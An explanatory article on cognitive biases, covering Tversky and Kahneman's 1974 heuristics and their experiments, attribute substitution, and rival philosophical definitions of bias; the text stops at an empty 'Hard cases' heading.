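# Cognitive biases: what the concept means, how the list of them grew, and whether they are errors

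## Where the idea came from and what the 1974 article showed

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of people's judgments from a stated standard. The errors tend to go in the same direction, so averaging over many people or occasions does not remove them. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, two psychologists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gave the idea its standard form in 1974. They studied judgment under uncertainty, or how people estimate things they cannot know for certain, such as who will win an election, whether a defendant is guilty or what a currency will be worth next year. Their article in the journal *Science* described thirteen biases and traced them to three heuristics, simple mental operations that replace a harder calculation.

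Calling a judgment biased requires a standard to compare it with, known as the norm. Sometimes the norm is a fact, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations, but in this research it is more often a law of probability. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) describe the conjunction rule as perhaps the simplest such law: two things together cannot be more probable than either one alone. Critics later disputed many of the norms, but the early experimenters mostly took probability theory as given.

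The law that matters most for what follows is Bayes' rule. It combines a base rate (how common something is in the population before any evidence about the particular case) with new evidence, and gives an updated probability. In the form of odds it is a single multiplication:

updated odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Kahneman and Tversky (1972) give an example in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, a research bulletin that they published in a more permanent form a year later. In a city where 85 percent of the cabs are Blue and 15 percent are Green, a cab hits someone at night and drives off. A witness says it was Green, and a court finds that this witness can tell the two colours apart four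 times out of five. The prior odds of Green against Blue are 15 to 85. If the witness is equally good with both colours, the testimony is four times as likely when the cab was Green (0.8) as when it was Blue (0.2). Multiplying gives odds of 60 to 85, so the probability that the cab was Blue is 85/145, or about 59 percent. The median answer of 35 people was 20 percent, which is the result of trusting the witness and ignoring the base rate. Another 36 people, who weren't told about a witness, gave a median of 80 percent, so people could use the base rate when they had no more vivid evidence.

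Bayesian calculation of this kind is a lot to ask of anyone in daily life. The American economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon had made a similar complaint about theories of choice in the 1950s. Economists assumed a decision-maker who knows every option and computes the best one. Simon argued that real people have limited time, information and ability to calculate, so they search only until they find something good enough. He called this bounded rationality. Kahneman's Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002), described his collaboration with Tversky as an exploration of the bounded rationality of intuitive beliefs and choices. The connection is looser than the shared term suggests. The 1974 article does not cite Simon, and Tversky and Kahneman found their heuristics by working backwards from patterns of error, whereas Simon had started from the limits on search.

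### The break with the intuitive statistician

Psychologists in the 1960s had a fairly favourable view of human statistical ability. In their usual experiment, a participant watched an experimenter draw coloured balls or chips from a container, then estimated the odds that it held mostly one colour. The researchers compared these estimates with the odds given by Bayes' rule and found that people revised their odds in the right direction, but not far enough. Ward Edwards, the psychologist most closely associated with this work, called this "conservatism" and treated it as a flaw in an otherwise roughly Bayesian process. Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach reviewed the field in their 1967 article *Man as an Intuitive Statistician* and found that statistical theory was a good first approximation to how people draw inferences.

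Tversky and Kahneman first challenged this picture by questioning professional researchers, the people who should have fitted it best. *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971, reprinted 1982) opens with a question they had handed out at meetings of the Mathematical Psychology Group and the American Psychological Association. A researcher has run 20 subjects and obtained a significant result (z = 2.23). What is the probability that a further 10 subjects, tested separately, will also give a significant result on a one-tailed test? The median answer was 0.85, but a rough calculation puts the probability slightly under one half. If the true effect is exactly as large as the one observed, halving the number of subjects lowers the expected z to 2.23/√2, about 1.58, which is a little below the 1.645 needed for significance. The researchers expected a sample of ten to resemble the population much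 more closely than samples that small typically do.

A year later, Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *Subjective Probability*, proposed a general mechanism: people judge an event probable to the degree that it resembles the population it comes from and reflects the process that generated it. Because sample size is not part of that resemblance, they predicted that it would have little or no effect on people's judgments. In 1973 they extended this work with a paper on the ease of recall (Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*) and another on forecasts about individual people (Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*).

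In the older account, people attend to the right quantities but give the evidence too little weight. In the new one, they answer a different, easier question, such as "how similar is this?", and ignore any quantity that has no bearing on it. The researchers behind the new account knew whom they were contradicting. One of the experiments in the 1972 bulletin comes from Ruth Beyth's master's thesis at the Hebrew University, titled *Man as a weak intuitive statistician*.

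The phrase "cognitive bias" is more safely dated to 1974 than to 1972, the year writers often give. The papers support 1972 better as a date for the idea. The phrase "predictable and systematic errors" appears in the abstract of *Subjective Probability*, "widespread and tenacious biases" in the 1972 bulletin, and "systematic biases" in the 1973 availability paper. The words "cognitive" and "bias" appear together in the closing discussion of the 1974 *Science* article, where they distinguish these errors from the effects of wishful thinking.

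### Three heuristics and thirteen biases

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, introduce their argument with an analogy from eyesight. People judge how far away an object is partly by how sharply they see it. This rule works because distant things do look hazier, but it also leads to predictable errors: people overestimate distances in fog and underestimate them in very clear air. Tversky and Kahneman treat judgments of probability in the same way. They explain why the shortcut usually works only in the case of availability, where people recall examples of common things better and faster than examples of rare ones. For the other two heuristics, they offer only the general remark that heuristics are "quite useful". Most of the article describes circumstances in which the shortcuts give wrong answers.

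| Heuristic | What people go by | Biases in the 1974 article |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Resemblance between a case and a category, or a sample and its source | Insensitivity to prior probability of outcomes; insensitivity to sample size; misconceptions of chance; insensitivity to predictability; illusion of validity; misconceptions of regression |
| Availability | Ease of recalling or constructing examples | Biases due to the retrievability of instances; biases due to the effectiveness of a search set; biases of imaginability; illusory correlation |
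| Anchoring | Adjustment from a starting value | Insufficient adjustment; biases in the evaluation of conjunctive and disjunctive events; anchoring in the assessment of subjective probability distributions |

### Representativeness

The article's first example is Steve, whom a former neighbour describes as shy, helpful, tidy and fond of detail. Is he more likely to be a farmer or a librarian? Steve resembles the stereotype of a librarian, but the probability that he is one also depends on how many librarians and farmers there are. There are many more farmers, and a reasonable estimate has to take that into account. Tversky and Kahneman called the failure to do so *insensitivity to prior probability of outcomes*, and most later writers call it base-rate neglect.

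The main test is the experiment with engineers and lawyers, which Kahneman and Tversky had reported in 1973. They told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short sketch of each person. They told another 86 that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five sketches, supposedly drawn at random from the hundred, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One sketch described Jack, a careful and conservative father of four who ignores politics and spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

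It looks impossible to mark these answers, since nobody knows how strongly a liking for mathematical puzzles points to engineering. The design gets round the problem. Let Q be the prior odds that a randomly chosen man is an engineer, and let R be the likelihood ratio of the sketch, in other words how much more probable such a sketch is for an engineer than for a lawyer. Bayes' rule gives the updated odds as O = Q × R. Then:

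- with 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, O(high) = (70/30) × R
- with 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, O(low) = (30/70) × R
- dividing the first by the second, O(high)/O(low) = (70/30) ÷ (30/70) = (7/3)² = 49/9, or about 5.44

R cancels when the odds in one group are divided by the odds in the other. However people interpret Jack's description, the odds that he is an engineer should therefore be 5.44 times as high in the group with many engineers as in the group with few. If he has a 50 percent chance of being an engineer in the group with few, he should have about an 84 percent chance in the group with many.

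The averages over the five sketches were 50 percent and 55 percent. One sketch described a married man called Dick, who was able and well liked by his colleagues. It gave no clue to his profession, so the right answers were 30 and 70 percent, but both groups gave a median of 50. When the experimenters asked about a man about whom they gave no information, the medians were the correct 30 and 70. Even an uninformative description led people to ignore the base rate.

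The *Science* article calls the two groups' answers "essentially the same", which is a slight overstatement. The five-point gap was statistically significant, so the base rate did have some effect, though only a small fraction of what Bayes' rule requires. Kahneman and Tversky also expected base rates to matter more where people have no clear stereotypes to match, as when judging which students will win a fellowship.

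Their other demonstration used a description of a graduate student named Tom W., supposedly written by a psychologist from personality tests Tom had taken in high school. In it, Tom was orderly, wrote mechanically, and had little sympathy for other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how similar Tom was to their typical student. A second group estimated how many students each field had. A third, 114 graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be in them. The likelihood rankings correlated at 0.97 with similarity and at −0.65 with the estimated size of the field. More than 95 percent of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities and education, although the second group had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The psychology students didn't trust the evidence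 either. Their median estimate was that predictions from such tests would pick the right field 23 percent of the time.

#### Samples and chance

The best-known puzzle in the article illustrates *insensitivity to sample size*. A town has two hospitals. About 45 babies are born each day in the larger and about 15 in the smaller. Over a year, each hospital records the days on which more than 60 percent of the babies born were boys. Asked which hospital recorded more such days, 21 of 95 undergraduates chose the larger, 21 chose the smaller, and 53 said about the same, defined in the question as within 5 percent of each other.

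The smaller hospital is the right answer by a wide margin. If the hospitals have exactly 15 and 45 births a day, and each baby has an even chance of being a boy, the probability of k boys among n babies is the number of ways to choose k from n, divided by 2 to the power n.

In the small hospital, 60 percent of the 15 births is 9, so a day with more than 60 percent boys has at least 10. The numbers of ways to get 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 boys are 3,003, 1,365, 455, 105, 15 and 1. They add up to 4,944 out of 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible sequences of births. The probability is 0.151, which means about 55 such days a year.

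For the large hospital, 60 percent of 45 is 27, so the count must be at least 28. Adding the same kind of terms from 28 to 45 and dividing by 2⁴⁵ gives a probability of 0.068, or about 25 days a year.

So the small hospital should record more than twice as many of these days. We can't easily tell how many of the 21 students who chose it understood why. Another 21 chose the large hospital, as we would expect if these students were ignoring size and guessing. Even if all 21 who answered correctly understood why, they were only 22 percent of the class.

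A second puzzle tests how people weigh the proportion in a sample against its size. An urn holds balls of two colours, two thirds of one and one third of the other. One person draws 5 balls and finds 4 red and 1 white. Another draws 20 and finds 12 red and 8 white. Who should be more confident that the urn is mostly red? Each red ball doubles the odds that it is (2/3 divided by 1/3) and each white ball halves them, so only the difference between the number of red and white balls matters. The first person has 3 more red than white, which gives odds of 2³, or 8 to 1. The second has 4 more, which gives odds of 16 to 1, and should be more confident. Yet most people feel that the first sample is much stronger evidence, because 80 percent of it is red, compared with 60 percent of the second. The odds they state are also far too low for both samples, an earlier finding known as conservatism. Tversky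 and Kahneman accepted that finding but offered a different explanation.

*Misconceptions of chance* come from the same expectation that a small sample will look like its source. People think the coin sequence H-T-H-T-T-H is more likely than H-H-H-T-T-T, which looks too orderly, and more likely than H-H-H-H-T-H, which looks unfair. Each has a probability of 1/64. The gambler's fallacy is another example. After a long run of red at roulette, most people feel that black is due, but later spins do not compensate for the run. It only becomes a smaller share of the total as more spins accumulate. Researchers made a similar error, the belief in the law of small numbers, which led them to choose samples that were too small and to expect too much of their replications. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, paid participants for accuracy and still found them exaggerating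 how often short runs of coin flips come out balanced.

#### Forecasts that are too bold

A forecaster with worthless information should predict the average for everybody. As the information improves, the forecasts can vary more, but they should vary as much as the outcomes only if the information is perfect. *Insensitivity to predictability* is the failure to keep forecasts closer to the average when the information is poor. In Beyth's study, people read accounts of a practice lesson by a student teacher. Some rated the quality of the lesson, and others predicted how good the teacher would be five years later. The two sets of percentile scores did not differ significantly, even though one lesson is weak evidence of how good a teacher will be in five years.

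The 1972 bulletin reports the same behaviour outside the laboratory. Assessors on the Israeli army's Officer Selection Board predicted the final grades of more than two hundred successful candidates at officer school. They knew from earlier research that their ratings correlated only modestly with results (0.20 to 0.40), so their predictions should have clustered around the middle. But the spread of predicted grades matched the spread of real grades almost exactly, except that the assessors predicted too few failures.

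People do sometimes take predictability into account, though. Kahneman and Tversky also had three groups predict students' grade averages from the same set of percentile scores. The first group believed the scores were the grade averages themselves, expressed as percentiles. The second believed they came from an unreliable test of concentration, and the third from a test of humour. The second group's predictions were as extreme as the first's. The third group's were noticeably less extreme, though still too extreme. People seem to moderate their predictions when a score clearly measures something else, but not when it is an unreliable measure of something relevant.

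The *illusion of validity* is the confidence people get in such forecasts from a good match between a description and an outcome, even if the description is thin or out of date. Psychologists who conduct selection interviews remain confident in them even though they know the research showing how poorly interviews predict. Consistency also raises confidence. People are surer about the final average of a student whose first-year grades are all B's than about that of a student with a mixture of A's and C's. But consistent information is often redundant, and redundant cues predict less well than independent cues of the same quality, so confidence can rise as accuracy falls.

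A 1973 result complicates the claim that people neglect these factors. The experimenters told some subjects that students like them made correct predictions from personality sketches in 55 percent of cases, and told others 27 percent. This hardly changed how the subjects ranked the likely fields, but their average confidence was 0.70 in the first group and 0.56 in the second. *Representativeness and fallacies of probability judgment*, a later review, argues that ignoring base rates, sample size and predictability is conceptually distinct from judging by resemblance, and that people do take such factors into account when they say how confident they are. That seems fair, since a person could judge by resemblance and then correct the result for the base rate. The experiments show that people mostly leave out this correction, and resemblance alone does not explain why.

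The last of the group is *misconceptions of regression*. Performance on any one occasion is part ability and part luck. An exceptionally good or bad performance usually involves luck that is unlikely to recur, so the next one tends to be closer to the average. Instructors at a flight school noticed that trainees whom they praised for a smooth landing usually did worse on the next one, while trainees whom they shouted at for a rough landing usually did better. They concluded that praise harms and criticism helps, but both changes would have happened even if they had said nothing. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that because people tend to reward others after good performance and punish them after bad, chance alone makes it look as if punishment works and reward does not.

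Training in statistics did little to prevent these errors. When Kahneman and Tversky put a version of the instructors' story to graduate students in psychology, not one mentioned regression. They also asked the same students to give a range for the true score of someone who had scored 140 on an IQ test with random error. A score that high probably includes some good luck, so the range should be mostly below 140. Of 108 students, 73 centred it on 140, and 11 put more of it above 140 than below.

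### Availability

People often judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. They might estimate the risk of a heart attack in middle age by thinking of acquaintances who have had one. This is sensible up to a point, because common things are generally easier to remember than rare ones. People are also good at judging how easily examples will come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman gave subjects seven seconds to guess how many words they could make from nine letters in two minutes, and the average guesses correlated at 0.96 with the number of words produced in other attempts at the same problems. But ease of recall also depends on things other than frequency.

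Fame can make a group seem larger than it is. To show this example of *biases due to the retrievability of instances*, the experimenters played recorded lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others reversed the sexes. Of the 99 people who judged whether a list held more men or more women, 80 picked the sex with the famous names, which was always the smaller group. Separate listeners, who wrote down the names they remembered, recalled on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. This is one of the firmer results in the set because the experimenters measured the supposed cause, ease of recall, separately from the error.

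*Biases due to the effectiveness of a search set* arise because memory is easier to search in some ways than in others. For example, it is much easier to think of words that begin with K than words with K as the third letter, although a typical text has twice as many of the second kind. Subjects were asked about five letters, K, L, N, R and V, all of which are more common in third position. Of the 152 subjects, 105 judged first position more likely for a majority of the letters, and the median estimate for each letter was two to one in favour of first position. According to the word count the researchers used, only eight consonants are more common in third position, and they chose all five letters from those eight. For most consonants, the same shortcut would have given the right answer. The experiment is still useful for finding out how people reach an answer, but its error rate doesn't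 measure how often the shortcut misleads people in ordinary use.

*Biases of imaginability* appear when people have to imagine examples because they have none to remember. There are 45 ways to choose a committee of 2 from 10 people and also 45 ways to choose a committee of 8, because each choice of 2 leaves a group of 8 behind. But small committees are easier to picture, and people's median estimates were 70 for committees of 2 and 20 for committees of 8. In the article's example from planning, people judge the risk of an expedition by imagining what could go wrong. They will overestimate the danger if the disasters they imagine are vivid, and underestimate it if the real dangers are hard to picture.

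The last bias in this group, *illusory correlation*, came from the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman. They showed untrained judges a diagnosis and a drawing of a person for each of several imaginary mental patients. Afterwards the judges greatly overestimated how often features that seem to belong together, such as suspiciousness and peculiar eyes, had appeared together. The judges had "rediscovered" much of the unfounded clinical lore about what such drawings mean, and they persisted in it even when the data contained the opposite relationship. Tversky and Kahneman explained this by availability, arguing that a strong association between two ideas feels like a memory of having seen them together. In their own experiment with pairs of personality traits, they found a smaller effect. Judgments of frequency were generally accurate, with what they called a slight but highly systematic bias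 towards the related pairs.

The 1973 paper also contains an experiment that the *Science* article leaves out. Subjects looked at a grid of six rows, each with five X's and one O, and considered paths that run down the grid through one symbol per row. They judged whether more paths had six X's or five X's and one O. The second kind is more common (40 percent of all paths against 33), but all-X paths are easier to trace, and 54 of 73 people thought those more numerous. The experimenters then turned the same problem into a card game, in which six players each draw from a deck where five sixths of the cards carry an X. This time 71 of 82 people gave the right order. Five X's and one O matches the proportions of the deck, so judging by resemblance happened to produce the correct answer. The new wording had changed which heuristic people used. This supports the claim that there are distinct heuristics,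 but it also exposes a gap in the theory, which offers only a loose rule (concrete instances favour availability, general proportions favour representativeness) for predicting which one a new problem will trigger.

### Anchoring

In the third heuristic, people start from an initial number and adjust it, usually too little, so their answers stay close to where they began. To demonstrate this *insufficient adjustment*, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who started from 10 and 45 percent among those who started from 65. The subjects had watched the wheel spin, so they had every reason to know that the number meant nothing. Paying them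 for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The article reports the medians but not the size of the groups.

People can also supply their own anchor. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. Someone multiplying from the left has time for only a few steps, which give 8, 56, 336 in the descending order and 1, 2, 6, 24 in the ascending order. The median estimates were 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

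Those numbers show two errors. The order of the factors changed the median about fourfold, which is the evidence for anchoring. The second error was larger, since the correct answer was 18 times even the better median. Both errors fit the idea that people extrapolate from a few steps and stop short. The study had already appeared a year earlier in the availability paper, with groups of 87 and 114 students. That paper included it among the experiments on ease of construction, as a case of people extending a first impression. The explanation is much the same in both papers, but using the same study for both heuristics suggests that the boundaries between them were not very firm.

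*Biases in the evaluation of conjunctive and disjunctive events* concern how people judge the chance that all of several events will happen, or that at least one will. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel let people bet on one of two events. A simple event was drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red. A conjunctive event was drawing red seven times running from a bag that was 90 percent red, with the marble put back each time. A disjunctive event was drawing red at least once in seven tries, again with replacement, from a bag that was 10 percent red. The probabilities are 0.50 for the simple event, 0.9⁷ = 0.48 for the conjunctive one and 1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52 for the disjunctive one. People preferred the conjunctive bet to the simple one and the simple bet to the disjunctive one, so they chose the less likely event both times. Anchoring explains this if people start from the chance of a single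 draw, 90 or 10 percent, and adjust too little.

The differences in probability here are too small to cost a bettor much, but the same errors matter more in planning projects and judging the safety of complex systems. A project that needs seven steps to go right, each with a 90 percent chance, succeeds less than half the time, but the 90 percent makes it feel safe. A reactor or a human body fails if any one of many essential parts fails, and people who anchor on the small chance of each failure will underestimate the overall risk.

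The remaining bias, *anchoring in the assessment of subjective probability distributions*, affects experts who have to state how unsure they are. An analyst might name a low value and a high value for a stock index, chosen so that the truth should fall outside them only 2 percent of the time. In most studies the truth fell outside about 30 percent of the time. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from their best guess and move outwards too little, and they tested this by changing the starting point. One group named values for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, that should carry odds of 9 to 1. A second group received the first group's median values and stated the odds for them. Their median answer was 3 to 1, though it should have been 9 to 1 if the form of the question made no difference. The form of the question also affected whether people with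 similar knowledge were too sure or not sure enough. The first group was overconfident, since events to which it had in effect given a 10 percent chance happened 24 percent of the time. The second group was underconfident, since it gave an average of 34 percent to events that happened 26 percent of the time.

### What Tversky and Kahneman concluded

The article is more favourable to heuristics than its reputation might suggest. Tversky and Kahneman call them "highly economical and usually effective", and say it is no surprise that people keep using them. They argue that the shortcuts must often work, since frequent things are easier to recall and distant things look hazier, but they don't measure how often. Their experiments deliberately use situations in which the heuristic and the norm disagree, so the results can show that people use a heuristic, but not how much it harms them in everyday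 life.

Tversky and Kahneman were firmer that these errors do not come from motivation. They wanted to set aside cases where wishful thinking, or a reward for reaching a particular answer, distorts judgment. Their evidence was that people made the errors even when offered money for accuracy. Subjects in the engineers-and-lawyers study expected a bonus for coming close to a panel of experts. In the path problem, 38 of 50 Stanford undergraduates were wrong despite the offer of a dollar for the correct answer. Payment also made no difference in the study of letters, where it is hard to see why anyone would prefer one answer about the position of the letter K to another. These sums were small, and they show only that a modest incentive does not remove the errors.

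Experienced researchers make the same errors when they think intuitively, so Tversky and Kahneman did not attribute them to ignorance. Statistical training helps people avoid elementary errors such as the gambler's fallacy, but they still make similar mistakes in problems whose structure is harder to see. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people learn so little about sample size and regression from a lifetime of examples because they do not group those examples in a way that would reveal the pattern. To find out whether they are overconfident, for example, people would have to collect all the judgments they felt 90 percent sure of and count how many were right, which hardly anyone does. Similarly, average word length varies more between the lines of a book than between its pages. Almost no reader notices this, despite having seen the evidence thousands of times, because people don't pay attention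 to average word length when they read.

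## What counts as a cognitive bias, and how it differs from a heuristic

A heuristic is a mental process, whereas a bias is a pattern in people's answers, which a researcher finds by comparing the answers with the norm. Tversky and Kahneman inferred heuristics from biases, and they subtitled their 1974 article "Biases in judgments reveal some heuristics of thinking under uncertainty". Kahneman later said that they studied errors partly for their own sake and partly as "diagnostic indicators of cognitive mechanisms".

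Their example of judging distance by sharpness shows how loosely a heuristic and a bias can be connected. Suppose that on an ordinary day the contrast of a distant outline halves with every 5 kilometres of air, and that a walker has learned this from experience. The walker sees a hill at a quarter of its full contrast, takes it to be two halvings away, and puts it at 10 kilometres, which is right. On a hazy day contrast halves every 2.5 kilometres. The same hill now has a sixteenth of its contrast, or four halvings, so the walker's estimate is 20 kilometres. In very clear air contrast halves only every 10 kilometres, the hill keeps half its contrast, and the estimate falls to 5. In general:

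estimated distance = true distance × (usual halving distance ÷ today's halving distance)

The walker follows the same rule each time and gets a correct answer, an overestimate and an underestimate. (Real walkers have other cues, such as the apparent size of trees, so their errors would be smaller.) In a place with two very clear days for every hazy one, this walker's errors about the hill can even average zero, although they are large and predictable on each kind of day. So whether judging by clarity leads to a bias depends on the conditions.

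Different processes can also produce the same error. Tversky and Kahneman used the same multiplication experiment as evidence for availability in 1973 and for anchoring a year later. Psychologists can therefore agree that a bias exists and still disagree about its cause. In *A Task-based Taxonomy of Cognitive Biases for Information Visualization* (2018), Dimara, Franconeri and colleagues sorted 154 biases by the kind of task in which experimenters had observed them, and noted that scientists still did not agree on their causes.

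People still often use "bias" and "heuristic" interchangeably, which is somewhat understandable given the history of "bias". In a book excerpt in Princeton Alumni Weekly, the philosopher Thomas Kelly traces the word's current uses to the English game of lawn bowls. Makers weighted one side of each ball, usually with lead, so that it rolled in a curve. The bias was something built into the ball, whereas psychologists mostly use the word for the resulting deviation, in their case a systematic one in judgment.

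Tversky and Kahneman weren't always careful about this either. They defined anchoring as a phenomenon in which different starting points yield different estimates, then treated it as the cause of other errors. "Availability bias" is also ambiguous. It can mean the habit of judging frequency by ease of recall or the overestimates that result, and in one passage Dimara and colleagues use it for a failure to recall everything relevant. Kahneman has acknowledged another confusion, since the availability heuristic depends on what psychologists now call accessibility, the ease with which something comes to mind.

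This loose wording is most harmful when people mistake it for an explanation. If someone overestimates the number of deaths in plane crashes and an observer blames availability bias, the observer may only have renamed the error. To explain the error, the observer needs separate evidence that crashes came to mind more easily, like the recall counts in the experiment with famous names.

### Attribute substitution

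In 2002 Kahneman and the psychologist Shane Frederick explained more precisely how a heuristic leads to a bias, through a process they called attribute substitution. A person who has to judge one property of a thing, the target attribute, instead judges another that comes to mind more easily, the heuristic attribute. The most likely substitutes are properties that people assess automatically. Kahneman's examples include size, distance, similarity, surprisingness and whether something feels good or bad. The person then converts the impression to the scale the question calls for, so that a strong resemblance becomes a high probability. Slower, deliberate thinking can catch the substitution, but Kahneman and Frederick think this check is usually lax.

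Frederick used a puzzle to show how lax people can be about checking their first thoughts. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Almost everyone first thinks that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. At Princeton, 47 of 93 students got this wrong, as did 164 of 293 at Michigan, though adding the two prices would have exposed the mistake.

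On this account, researchers can predict where biases will appear and what form they will take. Anything that affects only the target attribute will have too little influence on people's answers, and anything that affects only the substitute will have too much. Base-rate neglect fits this pattern, since a base rate affects probability but not resemblance.

A survey by Fritz Strack and colleagues (1988) gives an example outside probability. They asked students how happy they were with their lives in general, and how many dates they had had in the past month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first. Squaring these figures shows that the answers shared about 1 percent of their variation in the first case and 44 percent in the second. It seems that the second group had just been thinking about their love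 lives and reported how they felt about them as their general happiness, though researchers can only infer this substitution from the correlations.

Memories of pain may work in a similar way. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) had patients report their pain every minute during a colonoscopy and rate the whole experience afterwards. The procedures lasted between 4 and 66 minutes, yet the overall ratings barely correlated with their length (0.03). The ratings correlated at 0.67 with the average of the pain at the worst moment and the last. The patients appear to have judged a typical moment instead of the total pain.

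Attribute substitution covers representativeness and availability, as well as judgments based on liking or disliking, which the 1974 article did not discuss. Anchoring fits less well and needs a separate explanation. People who saw the wheel of fortune stop at 65 just had a number in mind, and did not judge some other property of the United Nations instead of the one they were asked about.

### Five definitions compared

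Tversky and Kahneman gave no formal definition of cognitive bias in 1974. They used the term for systematic errors that come from relying on heuristics, and they set aside errors that come from motivation. Rüdiger Pohl, who edited the psychology handbook *Cognitive Illusions*, later proposed five criteria, which Dimara and colleagues list. In Pohl's view, a cognitive bias:

1. reliably deviates from reality
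2. does so systematically
3. arises without the person intending it
4. is hard or impossible to avoid
5. stands out from the ordinary run of mental processing

The evolutionary psychologists Martie Haselton, Daniel Nettle and Paul Andrews, in *The Evolution of Cognitive Bias* (2005), used "cognitive bias" for cases in which the mind reliably produces representations that are systematically distorted compared with some aspect of objective reality. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist and prominent critic of the heuristics-and-biases program, defines bias more statistically in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), as a "systematic discrepancy" between the average judgment of a person or group and a true value or norm. Kelly gives the broadest account in *Bias* (2022), where he wants to cover biased referees, news reports and coins as well as biased minds. He treats bias as a systematic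 departure from a norm or standard of correctness.

| Definition | What departs | What it departs from | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 article | Judgments of probability and quantity | Laws of probability or known values | Comes from a heuristic, not from motivation |
| Pohl | A cognitive phenomenon, such as a judgment or memory | Reality | Unintended, hard to avoid, unlike normal processing |
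| Haselton, Nettle and Andrews | Representations in the mind | Some aspect of objective reality | None |
| Gigerenzer | The average judgment of a person or group | A true value or norm | None |
| Kelly | Almost anything, including people, methods and coins | A norm or standard of correctness | The norm must be genuine if "biased" is a criticism |

All five require the departure to be systematic, so scattered errors, or noise, do not count. They differ on almost everything else.

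Gigerenzer's phrase "a person or group" matters because a group's bias can differ from its members' biases. If half of a group overestimates something by 10 and the other half underestimates it by 10, the group as a whole has no bias, but every member may have one. Similarly, pooling the two groups' answers in the wheel of fortune experiment could easily hide the effect, which is a difference between the groups. That difference violates the norm that a meaningless number should not affect people's answers.

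Pohl and the evolutionary psychologists use reality as the standard, which works well for judgments of distance but badly for some of the best-known biases. Someone might think there is a 20 percent chance of rain tomorrow and a 30 percent chance of rain with thunder. No fact about the weather shows which number is wrong, but they can't both be right, because together they break the conjunction rule. Pohl includes errors in applying such rules, so he must mean "reality" broadly. Dimara and colleagues see the reliance on such rules as a major difficulty with the concept, because researchers disagree about the rules of good judgment and may adopt different ones in future.

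Judging beliefs against reality can also count too many errors as biases. The review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that people once believed the sun goes round the earth because their evidence pointed that way. The belief was false, almost everyone held it, and it must have been very hard to avoid. It arguably meets Pohl's first four criteria, but it would be odd to call it a cognitive bias. The reviewer's answer is that a belief should fit the evidence, a standard that a person with misleading evidence can meet and still be wrong.

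Pohl's criteria also make persistence part of the definition. Taken strictly, the fourth criterion means that nobody can call an error a bias until someone has tried and failed to train people out of it. The fifth is harder to reconcile with the 1974 article, in which the errors come from the same heuristics that people use successfully every day. Dimara and colleagues read the fifth criterion as excluding mundane mistakes, such as misunderstanding a question. They quote Pohl's remark that biases "pique our curiosity", though whether an error does so depends partly on what the observer expected.

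#### Kelly and his critics

Kelly's account is so broad that it includes errors most people would not call biases. Someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle" departs systematically from a standard of correctness, and so does a child who makes the same mistake in every long division. Kelly accepts that these cases count somewhat against his account, but replies that he is not trying to match every use of the word. He offers what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called an explication, a more precise concept that may depart from ordinary usage in marginal cases.

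A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the departure is bigger than that. He imagines a basketball referee who always calls the foul on the attacker when a defender moves sideways into the attacker's path, though the foul is the defender's. The referee makes this mistake equally often against both teams. On Kelly's account he is biased, but the reviewer considers him merely incompetent. The objection is fair for the everyday word, which suggests taking sides. It has less force against psychologists, who use "bias" as a technical term and would need only the consistent error.

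Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, defends a rival theory, the functional account, in which a bias need not be an error. Evidence usually fits more than one conclusion, and a bias is whatever systematically leads a mind to one of them. Her main example is from vision. A flat picture of a shaded circle could show a bump, a hollow or just a shaded circle, but people see a bump or a hollow, depending on the shading, because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. This assumption works well for animals that live under the sun, but the opposite one would work better for a deep-sea animal lit from below. Johnson therefore uses "bias" for part of the process of reaching a conclusion, much as Tversky and Kahneman used "heuristic".

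In his reply to critics, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), Kelly argues that many typical cases of bias are not best understood as ways of choosing between conclusions that fit the evidence equally well. For example, a referee who favours the home side may have seen the foul clearly. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, denies that "bias" has the neutral sense that Kelly gives it when he talks about coins. Kelly does not accept that every neutral use of the word is a misuse. This dispute matters for cognitive biases mainly because a writer who calls biases useful may mean Johnson's helpful assumptions rather than the errors that Tversky and Kahneman measured.

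### Hard cases

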